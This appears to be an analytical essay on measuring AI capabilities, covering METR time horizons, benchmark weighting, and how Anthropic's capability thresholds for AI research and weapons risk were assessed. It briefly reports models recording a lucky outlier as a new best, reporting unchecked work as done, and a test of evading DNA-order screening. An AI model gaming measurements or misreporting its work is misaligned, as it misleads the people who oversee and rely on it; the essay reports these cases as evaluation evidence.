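*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. It estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

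METR (2026) gives the formula as

P = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The suite has about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar tasks, and each task takes a person between one second and more than 20 hours. Models usually attempt each task eight times. METR gives tasks from large families less weight and fits each model separately, so adding a new model does not change the older models' horizons.

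Because each model has its own β, two models' curves can cross. This can't happen under the 1PL, or under Epoch's formula when it is applied to one benchmark. Suppose Model A has a horizon of 12 hours and β = 0.6, while Model B has a horizon of 8 hours and β = 1. Model A is more likely to pass tasks longer than about 4.4 hours, and Model B is more likely to pass shorter ones. Model B therefore ranks above Model A on the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times in five, with 2 hours against 1.2.

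Such crossings may be mostly noise. When METR left out whole families of tasks and predicted the results on them, a version with one slope for all models did best. With a common slope, the curves cannot cross, and the 50% and 80% horizons rank models in the same order.

Failing easy tasks that weaker models pass can raise a strong model's 50% horizon. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then recalculated it as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell to 9 hours, although the new results were strictly better. The original failures had flattened the fitted curve, which also raised the predicted success rate on very long tasks. Removing them made the curve steeper and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

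A few tasks can also change a model's estimated horizon substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving out the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models, the change was within 5–10%. Opus 4.6's drop came almost entirely from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had never passed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop reflects how strongly a few tasks can affect the estimate. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of formula.

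Human time is also an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models using IRT and a flexible curve that converts human time into AI difficulty. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. It may therefore be unsurprising when a model fails a 5-minute task and passes a 25-minute one, because the two tasks could be about equally hard for AI. Increasing a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is also much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

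The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually. A model with a 12-hour horizon on software tasks could have a horizon of only 7 to 18 minutes on visual ones.

Estimates for the strongest models are very uncertain. Cotra (2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's suite has few long tasks, and for many of those the human time is only an estimate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

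### When the mix of tasks decides the order

If the chance of passing each task depends only on a single ability, and every response curve rises with that ability, the stronger model is at least as likely as the weaker one to pass each task. Its expected score is therefore at least as high for any mix of tasks. Changing the mix can widen or narrow the gap, and luck can still reverse the observed scores. If each model is better at some kind of task, the mix determines which model has the higher expected score.

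In CAISI's results, it would take an extreme mix of domains to bring DeepSeek V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6. Averaged within each domain, Opus 4.6 leads by 14 points in cybersecurity, 10.5 in software and 17 in abstract reasoning, while DeepSeek leads by 0.5 points in science and 2.7 in mathematics. With equal weights for the five domains, Opus 4.6 is 7.7 points ahead. For the models to tie, mathematics would need about 79% of the total weight, with the rest split equally among the other four domains. The order is therefore fairly safe, but the size of the gap depends on which domains are included. Leaving out abstract reasoning, as the GLM-5.2 results do, would reduce it to 5.3 points.

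The mix of *difficulties* can matter too, if one model is better at easy tasks and the other at hard ones. Sun and colleagues proved a limit on how much it can distort a comparison. Rescale difficulty to run from 0 to 1, and let Δ(z) be the difference between two models' expected scores on tasks of difficulty z. D_B is the average of Δ over the benchmark's tasks, and D_μ is its average over the mix of difficulties that the evaluator cares about. Then

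|D_B − D_μ| ≤ L · W₁(ν_B, μ)

ν_B is the benchmark's own mix of difficulties, and μ is the intended one. W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance that tasks would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn one mix into the other. L is the fastest rate at which the difference between the models changes with difficulty. In words, the benchmark misstates the gap between two models by at most this rate times this distance. If the gap under the intended mix is larger than that product, the benchmark puts the models in the right order.

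Suppose Model A leads by 20 points on the easiest tasks, Model B leads by 30 on the hardest, and the gap changes steadily in between. L is then 0.5. If the evaluator wants difficulties spread evenly, B should be 5 points ahead. GAIA's distance from an even spread is 0.084, so the gap measured on GAIA can be off by at most 4.2 points, and B stays ahead. For MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the distance is 0.164, so the gap can be off by up to 8.2 points and A could come out ahead.

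The four agentic benchmarks in the study have distances between 0.036 and 0.084, while ten of the 25 benchmarks are at 0.10 or more. These distances are measured from an even spread, which Sun and colleagues defend as a neutral target when nothing is known about where the models differ. An even spread would be the wrong target for an evaluator who cares mainly about very hard tasks.

The bound doesn't account for changes in the kind of task, because the theorem assumes that a model's expected score depends only on difficulty. If one benchmark tests cryptography and another tests web security, two models can rank differently on them even if the difficulties are identical and the distance between the benchmarks is therefore zero. Sun and colleagues also estimated the difficulties with the 1PL, under which the stronger of two models leads at every difficulty, so their warning that models can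 change order applies only where the 1PL fails.

### Prediction against profiles

Single scales are useful because they can compare models that never took the same tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Benchmarks also stop separating models once all the models score near 100%, as Epoch AI points out, so following progress over several years requires linking old tests to new ones.

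The scales also predict well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' formula explained an average of 81% of the variance, although they had fitted it to those same scores. In a harder test, they related their capability estimates to METR time horizons for some models, then predicted the time horizons of the others. The capability estimates explained 85% of the variance in this test, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. Epoch has since added METR's time horizons to its index, so agreement between the current versions of the two measures is no longer independent evidence.

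These successes don't refute the objection that a single number hides each model's profile of strengths and weaknesses. Like a large first factor, good predictions for models far apart in ability don't rule out reversals between two frontier models. The second component in Epoch's own data, on which Claude models score high, is one such profile.

Trends are less vulnerable than the scores of individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) refitted the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the growth rate unchanged, but a bias that grows with task length would change it. Such a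 bias could arise if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which the analysis could not test.

A single scale is therefore better suited to tracking progress over years than to choosing between two models with similar scores for a particular job. Domain scores help with that choice only if they are based on enough benchmarks. Epoch requires only two per domain, but CAISI's two main software benchmarks rank Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in opposite orders.

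## What do reversals mean for capability thresholds?

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards or review. For example, a developer might require stronger security once a model can significantly help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody can test for that directly, so developers infer it from results on other tasks. These inferences often assume that tasks have a fixed order of difficulty, or that models have a fixed order of ability, and reversals weaken that assumption.

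### What current thresholds rest on

A threshold can apply to a single test, a suite of tests or an index. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports all three kinds of measurement. One test of modelling and designing biological sequences has levels at the 75th percentile of human participants and at the best participant's score. Mythos Preview passed the lower level on both parts of the test, but not the higher level on either. A suite of AI research tasks has levels measured in hours of expert work, and an index combines hundreds of benchmarks into one number.

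A suite also needs a rule for combining its test results. On three of the research tasks, the highest level represents 40 hours of expert work. Mythos Preview reached that level in forecasting and in speeding up low-level code, but not in writing a compiler, where it passed 77.2% of the complex tests and needed 90%. A rule that requires the highest level on only one of these tasks would flag Mythos Preview, but a rule that requires it on all three would not.

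None of these numbers is itself a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy describes its thresholds in words, and most other current rules do the same:

| Developer or regulator | Threshold | Role of test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy as of April 2026) | described in words, such as a doubling of the pace of AI progress | evidence for a judgement |
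| OpenAI (2025 framework) | "High" and "Critical" capability, described in words | preset scores on automated tests prompt a closer look |
| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | "critical capability levels", described in words | alert levels on early-warning tests |
| EU AI Act (2024) | more than 10^25 operations of training compute | one of several criteria by which the Commission can designate other models |

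None of these rules sets a limit on an overall capability index. The EU's compute limit is the only one that applies without a judgement about what the model can do. Like an index, it puts all models on one scale, so a small model that beats larger ones at something dangerous can fall below the limit. Reversals matter for the developers' thresholds mainly because they affect the evidence behind each judgement.

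### Ruling a capability out

A rule-out evaluation tests a model on a task that should be easier than a dangerous one. If the model fails, evaluators conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability. This conclusion follows if every model that can do the dangerous task can also do the easier one.

Failing an easier task is only probabilistic evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Suppose one model in ten has the capability. If such models fail the easier task 5% of the time and other models fail it 60% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 0.9%. If the dangerous models actually fail it 40% of the time, the same failure lowers the probability only to 6.9%. Repeating the test doesn't help if a model that fails once fails every time for the same reason.

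An evaluator therefore needs a task that is both easy for most models and a necessary step toward the dangerous result. Such steps are hard to identify because many agentic tasks have several routes to success.

In one test in the Mythos Preview card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse on the apparently easier version of a task. Anthropic gave models a set of crashes in the Firefox browser and asked them to turn one into a working attack. Two of the underlying bugs were much easier to exploit than the rest, and nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used them, but Sonnet did better when they were removed. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggests that Sonnet recognised the two bugs as promising, failed to exploit them and neglected the others. A failure on the original version would therefore have been poor evidence that Sonnet would fail the version without those two bugs.

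Developers also apply this logic to models. If a strong model does not cross a threshold, they infer that a weaker one does not either. Anthropic says its decisions on AI research for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 rest on a limit inherited from a more capable earlier model.

That inference is reasonable for a threshold that requires broad ability, but riskier for a narrow one. Mythos Preview did worse than both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on a test of evading the checks that companies use to screen orders for dangerous DNA. Anthropic doesn't explain why, so this may be chance or poor elicitation. But if Mythos Preview had scored below a limit on that test, the two weaker models could still have scored above it.

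### When an average flags the wrong model

Suppose an evaluator flags any model whose average ability exceeds 0.9. In the earlier example, Model A has abilities of 2.0 and 0, and Model B has 0.8 in both. The evaluator would flag A, whose average is 1.0, and clear B. But if a threat requires only the second ability, B is more dangerous. It has a 57% chance of completing a step of difficulty 0.5, compared with A's 38%. If an attack needs five such steps in a row, B completes it 6.3% of the time and A 0.8%.

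Lowering the limit to 0.8 would catch B, but it would miss an equally dangerous model with abilities of −1 and 0.8, whose average is −0.1. Any limit on the average that catches all such models will also flag many harmless ones.

The size of this problem depends on how closely the two abilities are related. Suppose both follow a normal distribution, and the dangerous models are the 10% with the most of the second ability. Even if the evaluator measures every ability perfectly, a limit on the average gives these results:

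| Correlation between the abilities | Dangerous models missed if the limit flags 10% of models | Share of models it must flag to catch 95% of the dangerous ones | False alarms among those flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 22% | 17% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 29% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 41% | 77% |

Capability thresholds are mostly meant for frontier models. These models are close in general ability, and correlations between their scores on different tasks tend to be lower. An average that predicts scores well across all models can therefore be a poor way to decide which frontier model needs safeguards against a particular threat.

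### How Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and development (R&D) would be met if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. The concern is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

Earlier system cards used the suite of research tasks to rule this out. Anthropic dropped that argument for Mythos Preview because recent models had passed the human reference levels on every task except the compiler test. If accelerating research required writing such a compiler, failing that test would have been enough to show that the model had not reached the threshold. Anthropic rightly did not argue this, since a model could speed up AI research a great deal without being able to write a compiler.

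Anthropic then looked for acceleration directly, using its own version of Epoch's index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It plotted the scores of its best models over time, fitted one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means capabilities are improving twice as fast as before. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three models marked the break between the lines.

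A single jump could produce a range like this. Suppose the newest model is six months ahead of a steady trend. If a line connects it to a model at the break, released T months earlier, the slope ratio is 1 + 6/T, which is 4.0 when T is 2 and 1.86 when T is 7. A model released soon after the break can therefore produce a high ratio even if progress then returns to its old pace.

Most of the index's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's score was uncertain, and Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty. The trend includes only models that set a new high. This makes sense for tracking the company's best model, but it means the trend cannot show reversals in which a new model scores below its predecessor.

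Anthropic uses the index to rule out an acceleration caused by AI, reasoning that if overall progress has not accelerated, AI cannot have accelerated it. This holds only if the other sources of progress have not slowed. If they slowed by half while AI doubled the pace, the index would not change.

In this case the index did show an acceleration, so Anthropic had to explain why the threshold had not been crossed. It gave four reasons:

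- Interviews with the staff involved indicated that the gains came from human research, done without much help from AI. Anthropic could not publish the details.
- The slope reflects the models that helped to build Mythos Preview. It cannot show how much Mythos Preview will speed up work on its successors.
- Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift.
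- Early reports that the model had made major research contributions shrank when the company checked them. Anthropic acknowledges a selection bias here, because it followed up only the positive claims.

The productivity estimate allows a rough calculation. If the rate of progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' output, and doubling that rate takes a 40-fold gain in output, the power is log 2/log 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold gain then makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. The result depends heavily on the power; if it were 0.5, the same gain would double the rate of progress.

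The final decision depended most on the judgement of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. The officer based this on talking with staff and watching them work. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold.

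The card supports this judgement with examples of mistakes that a competent employee would avoid. In one, the model reran identical code to get a lucky measurement and recorded the outlier as a new best. This too is a kind of rule-out argument, in which failures at simple tasks count against a demanding capability. It works well against the claim that the model could *replace* researchers, because a replacement would have to do the simple tasks too, but less well against the claim that it could *accelerate* them, because people can check its work. Anthropic accepts that narrow abilities could in principle cause a dramatic acceleration, but considers this unlikely and expects its staff would notice.

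An overall capability index would be a poor safeguard against a model that is much stronger at AI research than at other tasks. Suppose five of 200 equally informative benchmarks test AI research, and a model's results on those five suggest a capability 20 points higher than the rest do. Those five results would raise its overall score by only about half a point.

### What later assessments changed

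In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again reported the research tasks for comparison and did not rely on them for its decision. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities from the results.

The index now counted as evidence against acceleration. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview had scored two months earlier. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been a one-off jump, after which progress continued at its previous rate. But two months is too short to tell whether progress had accelerated. If Anthropic's index rises about as fast as Epoch's public one, roughly 14 points a year, it would gain 2.3 points in two months at the old pace and 4.7 at double that pace. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 extends about four points either way. The difference between the two models is probably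 less uncertain than this interval suggests, because errors from shared benchmarks partly cancel, but it is still weak evidence against a doubling.

Anthropic also gave more systematic evidence of simple failures. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, it found 41 (about 5%) in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 (about 2%) in which it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. These rates would be serious in an unsupervised researcher, but they are weaker evidence of how much the model could speed up a team that checks its work.

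Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, updated the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. In September, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the model's AI research abilities at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic again concluded that the model was far from replacing its researchers and that internal measures showed no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

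Outside testers also relied on more than their own tests. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) mainly used information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks, but did not intend these tests to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

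METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 a few days later. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research. In the system card, Anthropic stated, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day, Anthropic announced in a filing to US financial regulators that the company had met it. Anthropic based this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

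Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The change also makes reversals matter less for this threshold, because judging how fast a whole company is progressing doesn't require deciding which of its models is stronger.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, rejects the decision on the individual model and argues that Anthropic's decisions come down to "vibes". He agrees with the company that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for novel biological weapons, but wants to know what result would have changed its mind. In one trial, teams used the model to work on a difficult biological problem, and none of their reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. That is reassuring, but it is unclear what score would have triggered the threshold. Unlike an average, judgement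 can take a model's uneven abilities into account, but without a stated trigger, outsiders cannot tell whether the standard has moved.

### Other ways to set thresholds

The simplest alternative is a separate index for each domain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Some commentators had seen little difference between the two models. Epoch AI says this was because some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview and both models were near the maximum score on many of the older benchmarks.

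Even one domain can contain several abilities. For example, an attacker has to find a flaw in software and then develop a way to exploit it. Epoch's cyber benchmarks mostly measure exploitation, and no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code still separated the best models. Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploitation, but its lead at finding flaws was less certain. In curl, a heavily audited code library, it found one minor vulnerability and reported four that were not real. The company AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview.

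A limit on the cyber index could therefore miss a model that is excellent at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. That might not matter if an attacker used only that model, but an attacker could use one model to find flaws and another to exploit them, and limits on individual models don't address this.

Setting a separate limit for each ability would catch Model B in the earlier example, but measurements would be less precise and false alarms more common. If an evaluator divides 200 tasks equally among ten abilities, the standard error of a 50% pass rate rises from 3.5 percentage points to 11. If each of the ten limits has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model has a 40% chance of exceeding at least one. Limiting only the abilities that a specific threat requires would reduce false alarms, but the evaluator would have to understand the threat.

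Evaluators can also use a model's best result across several scaffolds, prompts or versions, as Anthropic did with versions of Opus 4.6. This suits a dangerous-capability test because an attacker can also look for the best setup. But if five setups are equally good and each score has a standard error of three points, the highest of the five scores will be about 3.5 points too high on average.

The best result can also correct a misleading average. Anthropic reran a test of speeding up AI training code about 30 times per model. Opus 4.8 averaged a 32.6× speedup, while its predecessor, Opus 4.7, averaged 50.7×. A threshold of 40× on the average would have flagged the older model and cleared the newer one. In the transcripts, Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of further improvements, but its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7. Someone who could run the model many times and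 measure each result would get those best attempts. Without a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, they would get something closer to the average.

Evaluators can also set the trigger below the level that worries them, to allow for poor elicitation and test errors. The margin may need to be large. Anthropic reran the training-code test because its earlier runs had used different types of processor, and the corrected scores differed from the published ones by between −0.5% and +59%. A change of scaffold had already more than doubled Opus 4.6's score on the test of speeding up low-level code. On an index that rises 14 points a year, a four-point margin triggers safeguards about three and a half months early.

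The last option is to require a review whenever a model completes a particular dangerous task, whatever its other scores. An external tester found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. A pass like this is direct evidence of the capability even if the model fails easier tasks, so this option requires no assumption about how tasks are ordered.

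A failure on the same kind of task is much harder to interpret than a pass. Mythos Preview did not complete a simulated attack on an industrial network, but its results on such tests were still improving when it reached the token limit. The tester therefore treated the results as a lower bound on what the model could do.

A capability threshold that is triggered by passing a single task can be triggered wrongly by a leaked solution, a weak grader or luck. If a harmless model has a 2% chance of wrongly passing each of 20 trigger tasks, it has a 33% chance of passing at least one. Requiring passes on two tasks lowers this to 6%, but would miss a model that can do only one dangerous thing. Rerunning the task and reading the transcript would usually be a better check.

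### What broad scores can still detect

Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns the overall pace of progress, so a broad score suits it well. Reversals between two models have little effect on a trend across many models and benchmarks. The score might not show sudden progress in one narrow area, but if that progress sped up AI research enough to matter, later models should improve on many benchmarks.

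A longer record can also distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. If a company's best model moves six months ahead of trend and progress then returns to its old pace, the slope ratio falls from 4 after two months to 1.5 after twelve. If the pace has doubled, the ratio stays near 2. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's progress on the capabilities index since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before, which is more than a single six-month jump would explain over a year.

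But this evidence arrives late. If the old trend is 14 points a year and the pace doubles, a model takes about three and a half months to get four points above the trend, and four points is roughly the margin of error on Mythos 5's score. By then, the company has made as much progress as it would have made in about seven months at the old rate. A broad score also cannot show which abilities have improved, so it may reveal that models are advancing faster but not that one of them has become good at evading DNA screening.

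How cautious a threshold should be depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a dangerous capability is 19 times as bad as applying safeguards unnecessarily, safeguards are worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 5%. In the rule-out example, the probability of danger after a failed test was 0.9% if tasks had the expected order and 6.9% if reversals were common. A developer could reasonably release the model without extra safeguards in the first case but not in the second.

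Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is easier to handle when the safeguards are not burdensome. Anthropic found it hard to tell whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known biological or chemical weapons. It applied safeguards anyway, including software that monitors for dangerous requests, so it mattered less whether the model was just above or just below the threshold. The same approach would be far more burdensome for the AI research threshold if the safeguard were to slow or stop the company's own research.
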